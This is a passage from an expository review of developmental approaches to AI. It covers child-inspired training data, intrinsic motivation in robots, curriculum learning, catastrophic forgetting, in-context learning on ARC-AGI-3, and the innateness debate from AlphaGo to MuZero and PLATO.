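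The tests and training also differ from how people use language. A person can judge whether a single sentence is grammatical, but BLiMP only tests whether a model can choose the better of two. Many of the most successful entries learned by filling in missing words using the words on both sides, while a listener has to rely on what has come before.

The word limit covers only the model a team enters, but the team may have trained dozens of others first to find the best size, learning rate or masking scheme. Choshen and colleagues acknowledge that richer groups can afford more of these trials. When a team keeps the settings that score best on BLiMP, its design reflects information about BLiMP that was not in the training text. The organisers reduce this problem by holding back some of the tests until two weeks before the deadline. Children also start with a design that came from a long search,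 in their case by evolution.

### Through a child's camera

Children learn from what they see as well as what they hear, and a few families have recorded some of both with cameras on their children's heads. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University reported in *Science* that a network had learned word meanings from 61 hours of one child's video, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and transcripts of what people said. The network learned to give matching internal representations to a video frame and the words spoken at about the same time, and different ones to mismatched pairs. Shown four pictures and a word, it picked the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a network can learn some words by simple association from a small part of one child's experience, although the researchers had supplied the speech as written words.

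In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) asked how much a network could learn about the physical world without language. They trained their Zero-shot World Model on BabyView, a dataset of 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children aged about five months to five years. At ten waking hours a day, that is about three months of experience.

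The network learns by prediction. It receives one video frame, f₁, and a random tenth of the small square patches that make up a second frame, f₂, recorded between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds later. It has to fill in the rest of f₂. If Ψ is the network and m the visible patches, training reduces the average of

‖f₂ − Ψ(f₁, m)‖²,

which is the squared difference between the real frame and the predicted one. The full first frame shows what everything looks like. The few patches from the second can show only where things have moved, so to predict well the network has to learn how movement in one place relates to movement elsewhere.

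Once the network is trained, the researchers extract what it has learned by making a small change to its input and comparing its predictions with and without the change. This requires no further training or labelled examples.

- **Motion.** To find where a point on a ball goes, they add a white dot there in the first frame and run the prediction with and without it. The place where the two predictions differ most is where the network expects that point to be.
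- **Depth.** They use the same dot on a pair of pictures taken side by side, like the views from two eyes. A near point shifts more between the pictures than a distant one.
- **Objects.** They move one patch of, say, a cup in the second frame and let the network predict the rest. Whatever moves along with the patch counts as part of the cup. They repeat this in eight directions and combine the results.

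Supervised systems, by contrast, learn from examples that people or simulators have labelled with the right answers. The scores below are for the smaller of the model's two versions, which has 170 million parameters.

| Task | Trained on BabyView | Trained on about 7,000 hours of varied video | Supervised systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following points between two frames (average accuracy) | 61.6% | 71.3% | 48.5% to 62.5% |
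| Judging which of two points is farther away | 94.2% | 98.1% | 88.3% and 89.3% from one picture; 100% from two |
| Outlining objects (overlap with the correct outline; 1 is perfect) | 0.496 | 0.522 | 0.506 for the best Mask2Former model; 0.622 for SAM2 |

These are impressive results for a network trained without labelled examples, but some of the comparisons favour it. CoTracker3, one of the supervised motion systems, normally works on whole videos, and its accuracy rises from 58.0% to 74.5% when it is given all the frames. The depth test was small, and the network had two views of each scene. The supervised system that also had two views made no mistakes. The new method adds little on objects, where DINOv3, a different self-supervised model, reached 0.484 after training on the same children's videos and 0.519 with sharper images.

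Aw and colleagues also built a test of simple physics, in which a hand pushes, lifts or removes things on a table. They showed the model where the hand had moved and asked it to predict the rest. In about 95% of trials, its prediction was closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture. This standard is lenient because a prediction that moves an object only part of the way can still pass. On a finer scale, where 1 means a perfect match with the outcome, the larger version of the model scored 0.84 for the object the hand was moving.

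The most striking result is how little video the network needed. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child, about 13 days of waking life, did about as well on most tasks as the version trained on all 34 children. The network did similarly well when it was trained on each clip only once, in order of the child's age, with some shuffling within periods of up to a day. This single-pass result is a better answer to the objection about repetition than any BabyLM entry.

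The result still depended heavily on the researchers' choices. Accuracy on depth fell from 94.2% to 71.8% when they hid 90% of both frames during training, instead of showing the whole of the first. It fell to 87.2% when they kept the original training but replaced the white-dot method with a standard comparison of the network's internal features. They also chose the size of the dot, how far to move a patch, and what to do with the difference between the predictions. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have supplied children with similar procedures, which makes the result relevant to what a learner needs at birth, though it is not evidence that a network could find those procedures by itself.

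The network also didn't choose what to look at. The child wearing the head camera decides to turn towards a noise, or to pick up a cup and drop it again to see what happens, and the network receives only the resulting video. It has no equivalent of the muscle and inner-ear signals a child uses to sense that its head is moving. To stop the network from mistaking a moving object for a moving camera, the researchers have to hold the corners of the picture still. They also choose which patch to nudge, though they suggest a later version might learn to do this itself.

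The model's knowledge is narrow as well. It can outline a cup and predict that the cup will move when a hand pushes it, but it has not learned what the cup is called or what people use it for. Because it works with only two frames, it also cannot track a cup that has been hidden behind a box.

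## Can a machine direct its own learning and keep learning in use?

A network trained on a child's head-camera video does not choose what it sees, and its weights stop changing when training ends. Some roboticists have tried to build machines that choose what to learn, while other researchers have looked for ways for a network to learn something new without losing old knowledge. Language models have complicated both efforts because they can learn a good deal during a single session while their weights stay fixed.

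### Raising a robot

Developmental robotics aims to build robots that learn many tasks through their own activity, as infants do. *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, published in *Science* in 2001 by Weng, McClelland and colleagues, set out the programme. They wrote that engineers normally start from a task, design a representation to suit it, and program the robot to use that representation. The robot learns if sensor data then adjust the program's parameters, but it still cannot do anything the representation leaves out. For example, a robot built this way to sort parcels may get better at sorting them but will never learn to fold clothes.

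Under their alternative, engineers design a body and a general "developmental program", which starts running at the robot's "birth". People then raise the robot by interacting with it. The programmer does not know what tasks future owners will teach, so the program has to form its own representations, learn while the robot is acting, and build complex skills on simpler ones, such as learning to hold a pen before learning to write.

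Their evidence that one program might serve many purposes came from experiments on ferrets whose optic nerves had been rerouted into the hearing pathway early in life. The auditory cortex gradually took on an organisation normally found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets learned to perform visual tasks with it. Weng and colleagues concluded that the cortex develops by principles that work for both sight and sound. They reasoned that these principles should be simpler than the world an animal learns about, so a developmental program should be easier to write than separate programs for vision, speech and everything else. Turing's proposal for a child machine rested on a similar expectation.

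A person pushed SAIL, one of the first such robots, along the corridors of a large building, and it could then navigate similar corridors by camera. It also learned to recognise and reach for toys. Its minders pressed a "good" or a "bad" button, much as Turing had proposed. Another robot, Darwin V, learned to recognise objects wherever they appeared in its field of view. The article gives no error rates and no measured comparison with hand-programmed robots, so these examples show only that the approach could work on a small scale. Language models have since met one of the approach's requirements, because pretraining prepares them for tasks their developers never listed. But pretraining relies on a fixed body of text and ends before anyone uses the models.

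### Curiosity as a fall in error

A robot without an assigned task needs a way to decide what to do next. One solution is intrinsic motivation, a reward the system generates for itself. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) based this reward on how quickly the robot's predictions were improving.

Earlier designs had often sent the robot wherever its predictions were worst. This works in a tidy environment, where a large error means there is something left to learn. In an ordinary room, the robot might discover that running fast into a wall produces a bounce it can never predict, and keep doing it. Oudeyer and colleagues instead measured learning progress. If ē(t) is the average of about 25 recent prediction errors in one kind of activity, then

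progress = ē(t − 15) − ē(t),

where the 15 steps count only attempts at that activity. Suppose a robot has three activities available:

| Activity | Earlier average error | Current average error | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a screen of random noise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Watching its own leg move, which it has mastered | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Pushing a ball | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A progress-seeking robot pushes the ball until the error for the ball levels off, then moves on to something else, whereas an error-seeking robot would watch the noise. The progress-seeking robot also sometimes acts at random, which gives it a chance to find new activities.

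The robot has to compare errors within one kind of activity. If it compared its current error with the error from whatever it had just been doing, switching from the ball to its own leg would look like a fall in error from 0.4 to 0.05. This would be the largest reward available, and the robot would keep switching without learning anything. But nobody tells the robot which situations belong together, so the program begins with a single region covering every combination of sensor readings and actions. When a region has collected too many examples, the program splits it at the point that best separates different outcomes. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.

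Oudeyer and colleagues first tried this in a simulation where a robot's sounds affected a toy. The effects were unpredictable in one frequency range, easy to learn in another, and harder to learn in a third. The robot started with the easy range, then moved to the harder one and spent 85% of its time there. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the harder range about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random.

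For their Playground Experiment, they put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. It could turn its head, swing a leg, or crouch and bite, but it could not walk. Its sensors registered whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. At the start, it had no information about which actions worked on which toy.

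In one run, the robot began by acting at random, then spent a while just turning its head. Next it bit and bashed in all directions, whether or not there was anything there. It then looked around one of the objects for a time before concentrating on biting the toy it could bite. Finally, it bashed the other toy while looking at it, which let it detect the swinging.

Each run took most of a day, so the researchers built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. The simulated robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run and of successful bashing in 78% of runs. In 34% of runs, it followed the full sequence, from looking, to aimless attempts, to well-aimed ones for both actions.

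The design made this order more likely, though nobody had programmed it. Looking depended on two adjustable numbers, biting on three and bashing on four, so the actions the robot usually mastered first were those with fewer possibilities to explore. The toys also returned to rest before each new action, so the robot never had to learn that an action could matter several steps later, as it would when stacking cups or opening a cupboard.

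### When the order of lessons helps

A machine can use its learning progress to set the order of its own lessons. In curriculum learning, engineers usually choose the order. Oudeyer and colleagues thought this impractical for a robot that must learn thousands of tasks, and warned that people misjudge what is easy for a machine.

Elman (1993), *Learning and development in neural networks*, is the classic evidence for starting small. Elman trained networks to predict the next word in sentences with clauses inside them, such as "The boys who the dog chases run." To expect "run" and not "runs", a network has to keep track of "boys" while it processes the words about the dog. The networks failed when they had their full memory from the beginning, but succeeded when Elman severely limited it at first, by wiping it every few words, and then gradually lengthened it. A network with a short memory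 could learn only from short stretches of text, and what it learned there helped with longer ones. His earlier account, *Incremental Learning, or The Importance of Starting Small*, reports that training also succeeded when the network stayed the same and the sentences gradually became more complex.

The result did not hold up well. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, found that similar networks could learn when given complex sentences from the start, and that delaying those sentences often made learning worse. Elman's failures may have depended on the details of his training procedure as much as on the order of the material.

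Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave the idea a more general form in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). If P(z) is the full distribution of training examples, the learner sees them at stage λ in proportion to

W(z, λ) × P(z),

where W is a weight between 0 and 1. At first, W is high only for easy examples. It then rises until it equals 1 for all of them, so training ends on the full distribution. In one experiment, networks that began with squares, circles and equilateral triangles later classified rectangles, ellipses and irregular triangles better than networks trained on the harder shapes throughout. Bengio and colleagues suggested that the easy examples lead training towards a better set of weights, which it might not find if it began with the whole problem.

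Starting with easier tasks probably helps most when the hard task alone gives a learner almost no feedback. A robot rewarded only for fetching a cup from a closed cupboard may try for days without getting a reward, whereas practice at opening cupboards gives it feedback at once. A model learning to predict the next word gets an error for every word, even in a difficult sentence, which may be one reason hand-made curricula brought only marginal gains in the BabyLM Challenge.

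### Play and staged rewards in 2026

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, revived robot play with a language model in charge. The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, looks at a simulated scene and proposes things to try. It writes a program for the robot, checks what happened, and tries again if the attempt failed. When an attempt succeeds, the system saves the useful parts of the program in a library. The robot chooses the proposed task with the highest value of

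novelty × 4r(1 − r),

where r is the robot's average success rate on the skills the task requires. The second factor is 1 when r is 0.5, but only 0.36 when r is 0.9 or 0.1. Novelty for each combination of object and skill is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of earlier attempts, so it falls from 1 to 0.5 after three tries.

This rule favours tasks of middling difficulty, whether or not the robot is getting better at them. If a gripper slips at random half the time, its success rate may stay near 0.5 however long the robot practises. Learning progress on that skill would be zero, but the second factor would stay at its maximum, and only the novelty term would eventually move the robot to another skill.

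Zhang and colleagues compared this curious play with random play and no play, allowing 50 rounds of practice in each case. They then tested the robot on new tasks in the LIBERO-PRO simulator, using either a basic control program or their full system of planners and checkers:

| Practice before the test | Success with the basic program | Success with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 36.3% |
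| Random play | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| Curious play | 32.3% | 44.3% |

Curious play helped in both cases, but random play helped very little. The headline gain of about 20 points combines the effect of play with that of the better execution system, which added 13 points without any play. In another simulator, where the robot had never practised, the saved skills raised the basic program's average success from 40.3% to 49.1%. Success at lifting an object with two arms rose from 10% to 34%, although the robot had practised with only one, while success at passing an object between two arms fell from 24% to 20%. On a physical robot, successes rose from 24 to 31 out of 80, a difference that chance could easily produce.

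Work on staged rewards gives less support for copying child development. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find keys and open doors in two small grid worlds. Besides the reward for finishing, an agent could receive bonuses for changing its own state, for visiting unfamiliar states, and for being near the goal. The three bonuses represented, in order, a newborn's pleasure in making things happen, an infant's taste for novelty, and an adolescent's sensitivity to reward. Each bonus had a weight that could change during training.

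When the bonuses followed this human order, the agents scored zero on both tasks in all ten training runs. Agents that received only the reward for finishing averaged 0.668 on one task and 0.871 on the other, out of a possible score just under 1. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba also looked for better weights using evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the schedules that work best. The best schedules scored 0.744 and 0.902. Every schedule the searches found gave novelty the most weight early in training.

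These results do not mean that the human order is wrong, because the bonuses themselves may have hindered learning. Agents with constant, equal bonuses also scored zero on both tasks. An agent collects bonuses at every step until the episode ends, so it may gain more by wandering near the goal than by reaching it. Two of the four search methods also found schedules for the second task that failed completely in seven runs out of ten. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did no significance tests, because ten runs might be too few to detect differences of this size.

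### Why new learning erases old

A robot that directs its own learning still has to retain what it learns. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when they train on something new. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this with a network that had learned to add one to a number. When they trained it to add two, it quickly lost its ability to add one.

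The cause is the training rule, which changes each weight in whatever direction reduces the error on the current examples. Suppose a household robot has learned to handle cups and then trains only on tools. Many of the weights that help it grip a cup also affect how it grips a screwdriver. If a change improves the screwdriver grip but ruins the cup grip, the training program still makes it, because the current examples include no cups and the error doesn't reflect the damage.

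The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. It works well but requires storage and extra computing power, and the old data may be private or no longer available. Some systems train a second network to generate imitations of old examples, but the first network can then learn the mistakes in them. Sleeping animals seem to do something similar. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, cite evidence that sleeping brains replay recent experiences at high speed, sometimes in new combinations.

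Another approach protects the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. In elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, training on a new task minimises

E = E_new + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where E_new is the error on the new task, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. The number λ sets the strength of the protection. With λ = 2, moving a weight by 0.2 adds 0.2 to the total if F is 5, but only 0.0004 if F is 0.01. The training program therefore makes most of its changes where they do little damage. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, this method preserved far more skill than ordinary training, though the network did not match ten separate networks. As tasks accumulate, fewer weights remain free to change.

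Engineers can also freeze the old network and add new modules for new tasks. New learning then does not overwrite the old weights, but the system grows with every task and needs a way to select the right module. Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own predictor partly to prevent such overwriting, but they recognised that separate modules do not easily share what they learn. In a single network, practice with cups can help with bowls because both use the same weights, but this sharing also makes forgetting possible.

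Developers of large models mostly avoid the problem by training a new model on old and new data together. Fine-tuning an existing model is cheaper but adds new facts less reliably.

### Learning without changing the weights

In-context learning avoids catastrophic forgetting because it leaves the weights alone, but its lessons are lost once they leave the model's input. Stored notes can last longer. The library in Zhang and colleagues' system stores notes as working code, and the system also records lessons from failed attempts, such as a step the robot should have taken first. When a new task starts, the system retrieves whatever looks relevant and adds it to the model's input. The language model never changes, which is why Zhang and colleagues could give the same library to a different control program without fine-tuning. People can read, correct or delete such notes, as they can the entries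 in a knowledge base.

Notes help only when the system retrieves the right ones, and Zhang and colleagues report that an unsuitable skill can make performance worse. Their robot is also limited to the basic movements its control software provides. It can save a better sequence of grasps, but notes cannot make it better at sensing when a cup is slipping, whereas practice that changed the weights of a suitable controller might. In their experiments, the robot learned only during play, because the library was frozen before the test.

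### Do deployed models learn nothing?

Cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux, neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik claim that AI models, once deployed, "learn essentially nothing". They argue that people do the learning on a model's behalf. Engineers collect and filter its data, decide when to move from prediction to reinforcement learning, measure the results, and build another model when the world changes. A child does most of this without help. A toddler with a new toy may try random actions with it, watch another child, follow an adult's instructions, or pause to imagine what the toy could do.

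Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture with three parts:

- **System A** learns by observation. It predicts what it will see or hear, as the network trained on head-camera video does.
- **System B** learns by action. It tries things and adjusts its behaviour according to the results, as in reinforcement learning.
- **System M** controls the other two. It monitors signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, and decides what to attend to, what to store or replay, and when to observe, act or learn.

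Systems A and B should make each other more efficient. Learning by action alone takes a huge number of attempts, which System A can reduce by predicting an action's results before the robot tries it. System A cannot distinguish causes from coincidences by observation alone. If cups often fall when a cat is nearby, System B can push a cup with no cat in the room to see whether it still falls. Oudeyer's robot already had simple versions of all three: a predictor, a way of choosing actions, and a measure of progress that directed it from one activity to another.

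Building System M is the difficult part. Dupoux and colleagues suggest fixing its rules at "birth" and finding good ones by simulated evolution. In an inner loop, an agent lives a whole simulated life while System M directs how Systems A and B learn. An outer loop scores that life and adjusts the starting design. Each life yields only one score, so the search would need millions of lives, each with millions of experiences. The researchers think fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are probably decades away.

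Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. They acknowledge work on models that adapt while in use, including some that update their weights during a test, but consider these minor variations on a rigid system. They also mention that users can adapt a deployed model through prompting, but do not count this as learning by the model.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The claim looks weaker beside the results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it must work out how things behave and what the goal is. Dupoux and colleagues themselves recommend a similar test, which would count how many trials people and machines need to learn a new video game.

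According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all the environments, while the best frontier model at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, the foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave Astra's score as 62.7% with the standard harness, the same software that connects every developer's models to the environments.

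A system that learned nothing after deployment could not do this well in environments it had to work out as it went along. The model acts, observes the result, and uses it to choose its next action. In Dupoux and colleagues' terms, it generates some of its own data. This is more than a user adapting the model by prompting, because nobody writes out what the model should learn.

But the learning takes place in context, and the weights do not change. Once an environment is finished and its record has left the model's input, the model is the same as before. Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI, so a better way of handling what the model had already seen and done could add 37 points without further training.

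The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% came from companies training new models, not from Opus 4.6 improving through six months of play. Engineers chose the data and the rewards, which is the arrangement that Dupoux and colleagues criticise. The new models may be better at working out unfamiliar rules in general, or they may have trained on many similar games. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

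The results therefore contradict the claim that deployed models learn essentially nothing, but are consistent with the narrower claim that they keep nothing in their weights. Researchers could test for lasting learning by giving one system a long series of environments, clearing its input after each, and checking whether it needed fewer actions in the fiftieth than in the first. Running the series with and without stored notes would show how much the notes contributed.

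A system that passed such a test would pose a safety problem, because a system that keeps learning may stop behaving as it did when its developers tested it. Dupoux and colleagues warn that greater freedom to explore makes it harder to guarantee that a system will keep to its intended goals. A reward that the system generates for itself can also mislead it, as with the robot that keeps running into a wall. They suggest auditing such systems and letting people intervene in System M. Auditing would be easier if the system stored what it learned in notes, which an inspector can read and delete, than if it stored it in the weights, where the inspector would have to find it among everything else the network had learned.

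## How much must be built in before learning starts?

Before the robot dog learned about its toys, its designers had chosen its sensors, movements and reward. Every learner needs a starting point like this, because examples alone never determine what to conclude about a new case.

### Why no learner starts blank

Suppose a robot describes cups by three yes-or-no features: cracked, large and blue. That makes eight kinds of cup, and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules about which kinds leak. The robot tests five kinds and finds that the cracked ones leak and the others do not. Eight of the 256 rules still fit, because each of the three untested kinds may leak or not. For any untested kind, four of these rules predict a leak and four do not, so the robot can only guess if it treats all eight rules alike.

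To do better, it has to prefer some rules to others, for example those that mention only one feature. Such a preference is an inductive bias, which is anything in a learner's design that makes it favour some generalisations over others before it sees data. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that if every possible rule is equally likely, all learners make the same average number of errors on cases they have not seen, a result now known as the No Free Lunch theorem. In the cup example, any predictions about the three untested kinds are right 1.5 times out of three on average.

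But the real world is far more orderly than a rule picked at random, so a bias that suits it can help a great deal. The theorem implies that a learner needs something built in, though very little could be enough. The dispute is over what to build in and how much.

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the options in a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

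where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k, and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

An engineer can build four kinds of things into a system before it starts learning. Facts include "cups hold liquid" and the rules of Go. Concepts, such as object and cause, help the learner divide up the world, but it still has to find out which objects exist and what causes what. Architecture is the arrangement of the system's parts, including how the units of a network connect and whether a program searches ahead. The learning rule determines what counts as an error and how the weights change in response. Someone who rejects built-in facts may still want a lot of built-in architecture.

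### The case for innate concepts

Plato believed in innate knowledge and Aristotle opposed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, sided with Plato. In *The Well-Designed Child* (1997), he pointed out that objects continue to exist when nobody perceives them and usually move along continuous paths. He thought evolution had very likely designed children to interpret what they see in terms of such objects. In a 2007 talk with the same title, he contrasted this child with a "Lockean baby", named after the philosopher John Locke, which starts as a blank slate much like Turing's notebook. He suggested giving a robot child the abilities that real children seem to have at birth, and improving on them where possible.

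The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others have looked for such abilities in infants. Babies cannot answer questions, so experimenters compare how long they look at possible and impossible events, a method called violation of expectation. In one experiment, an object disappears behind a pillar and comes out from behind a second pillar without crossing the gap between them. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that infants of two and a half months look longer at this than at an object that moves continuously.

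In an email that Marcus quotes, Spelke lists at least six systems of "core knowledge". They deal with objects, agents and their goals, social beings, approximate number, the geometry of places and the geometry of shapes. She doubts there are many more, because an infant would then need more information to work out which system to use.

Infants of two and a half months have already spent hundreds of hours looking at things, so their knowledge may not be innate. They may also look longer at a scene for reasons unrelated to physics. Animals provide clearer evidence, and Marcus cites experiments in which newly hatched chicks seemed to recognise faces and distinguish the movement of living things from other movement. This makes it plausible that brains come with some concepts, but a machine might still manage without them.

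In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues used the speed of human learning to argue for giving machines an early grasp of physics and of other minds. They took no position on whether children have this grasp at birth. An Atari-playing program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained for about 924 hours on each game, while the people it was compared with had about two. The argument weakened in 2021, when a program called EfficientZero, which had no built-in concept of an object, achieved a median score above the human benchmark on 26 Atari games after two hours' play on each.

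Marcus proposed ten things to build in, including objects, causality, paths and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. In a 2017 debate, Yann LeCun replied that none of them needed to be innate. But LeCun's best-known invention, the convolutional network, builds in another item on the list by checking for the same small patterns at every position in a picture, so it does not have to learn separately what a cup looks like in each corner.

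Marcus also argues that learning from experience is sometimes too dangerous. A baby ibex on a cliff is better off with some innate ability to climb than with a flexible brain that needs many falls to learn, and the same goes for a robot that carries boiling water.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. He argued that researchers repeatedly build in what they know about a problem, which helps at first, but progress then stalls, and a general method based on search or learning overtakes theirs as computing gets cheaper. In the 1970s, for example, speech recognisers that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more computation. Sutton wants researchers to build in only the means of discovering knowledge. He would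 leave out concepts such as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, which cover much of what Spelke considers core knowledge.

Sutton credits massive search for the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, but Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue also contained a lot of expert chess knowledge. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks keep convolution and some other built-in assumptions.

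Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that human design had only moved elsewhere, since people still design the network, choose the training regime, and collect and label the data. He gave the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but the colour a camera records depends heavily on the light, and the network had not learned to allow for this from tens of millions of training images. An engineer could build in a stage that corrects for lighting, or assemble a vast set of labelled pictures to teach the same thing. Brooks counts both as building knowledge in, and wants any comparison of methods to include all the human effort and electricity they use.

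Brooks is right that the design work moves, but a good architecture can help with every picture, while a rule about red stop signs helps only with stop signs. More data can also replace some of what the architecture builds in. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a network that divides a picture into patches and has to learn most of the relations between them. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them when trained on up to 300 million.

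In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton extend the argument to language models, which learn from what people have written. They suggest that an agent trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and would have to test its ideas against the world to do better. They want future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more through practice. Human knowledge therefore helped it begin, even if it did not limit what came later.

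Dupoux and colleagues propose simulated evolution, but this would not settle the dispute. Marcus argues that evolution is a way of producing built-in knowledge rather than just another form of learning, so a learner that needs an evolved start is not a blank slate.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's game-playing programs provide the best test of the argument, because each removed some of the human knowledge in the one before.

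AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. Its input included hand-designed features, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones. It chose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of moves and keeps statistics on how they turn out.

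AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games and dropped the hand-designed features. Its network receives the positions of the stones, and produces a probability p(m) for each move m and a forecast v of the result. The tree search uses both to look ahead, and arrives at better probabilities, π(m). When a game ends with result z (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(m) ln p(m),

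plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term brings the forecast closer to the real result, and the second makes the network more likely to choose the moves that the search preferred. The next search then starts from a better network. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. It was better at predicting human moves but worse at Go.

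DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning from a blank slate. Marcus disagreed, because programmers had supplied the rules, the board, the tree search, a convolutional network, and a procedure that used the fact that a Go board can be rotated or reflected. He also noted that the Atari program had learned without game rules or tree search. He concluded that AlphaGo Zero illustrated "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with", and thought DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it removed the remaining built-in parts.

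AlphaZero, later in 2017, used one method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It gave up the rotation procedure because chess and shogi lack that symmetry. MuZero (2019) then removed the rules from the search. It learns three functions:

s = h(o), (r, s′) = g(s, m), (p, v) = f(s).

Here h turns observations o into an internal state s, g predicts the reward r and the next state s′ after a move m, and f predicts good moves and the final result. MuZero searches ahead using these predictions instead of the real rules. Its internal state need not resemble a board, as long as the predictions are accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and learned 57 Atari games.

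| Program | Human knowledge removed | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | (starting point) | Human games, designed features, rules, tree search, convolution |
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games and designed features | Rules, board symmetry, tree search, convolution |
| AlphaZero | Board symmetry | Rules of each game, tree search, convolution |
| MuZero | Rules used in looking ahead | Tree search, convolution, a list of legal moves in the current position |

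Marcus's prediction was wrong about the rules but still stands for tree search, which every program in the series kept. MuZero could learn the rules only because it played vast numbers of games in simulators that already contained them. A household robot cannot learn how cups behave through that much trial and error, because it would break too many of them.

Built-in knowledge can also reduce the practice a system needs. David Wu's Go program KataGo (2019) added Go-specific features and training targets to AlphaZero's method, along with more general improvements. It surpassed a leading reproduction of AlphaZero with about a fiftieth of the computation. Wu attributed much of the reduction to the general improvements, but the Go-specific additions also helped.

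### Physics with and without objects

Everyday physics is a more direct test of whether a learner needs the concept of an object. Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind built this concept into a model called PLATO. The objects in its input videos are already outlined and matched from one frame to the next. One part of the model compresses each object's picture into 16 numbers. Another predicts those numbers for the next frame from the object's past and its interactions with other objects. PLATO is given the objects but has to learn how they behave. For comparison, the researchers built "flat" models that describe the whole scene with a single list of numbers.

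The researchers tested the models with a version of the method used with infants. Each test has two possible videos and two impossible ones, made by cutting up the possible videos and joining the pieces differently. Both pairs contain the same frames, and even the same pairs of neighbouring frames, so a model cannot pass by spotting one strange picture or sudden jump. "Surprise" is the squared difference between the predicted and actual pictures, added up over the video. A model passes a test if its surprise is greater for the impossible pair. Guessing would pass 50% of the tests.

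| What the test violates | PLATO | Flat model of equal capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity (objects do not jump from place to place) | 89.1% | 71% |
| Inertia (objects do not change direction without cause) | 72.7% | 69% |
| Persistence (hidden objects still exist) | 67.8% | 51% |
| Solidity (objects do not pass through each other) | 71.9% | 50% |
| Unchangeableness (objects keep their shape and other properties) | 65.6% | 49.3% |

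The flat model's two higher scores varied widely between training runs. PLATO needed only 28 hours of video to do well, but it showed no effect without training, so the built-in concept of objects was not enough by itself. PLATO also scored between 76.5% and 97% on another group's videos, with unfamiliar shapes such as rabbits and bowling pins. But in preliminary trials, the flat models came much closer to PLATO when the training videos resembled the tests. The built-in concept seems to help most when a learner has to generalise far beyond what it has seen.

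Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a model that has to manage without built-in objects. V-JEPA, developed at Meta, learns from ordinary videos by predicting parts that training hides from it. It predicts a learned summary of the missing part instead of its pixels. If V is the visible part and H the hidden part, training reduces

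‖p(f(V)) − f̄(H)‖₁,

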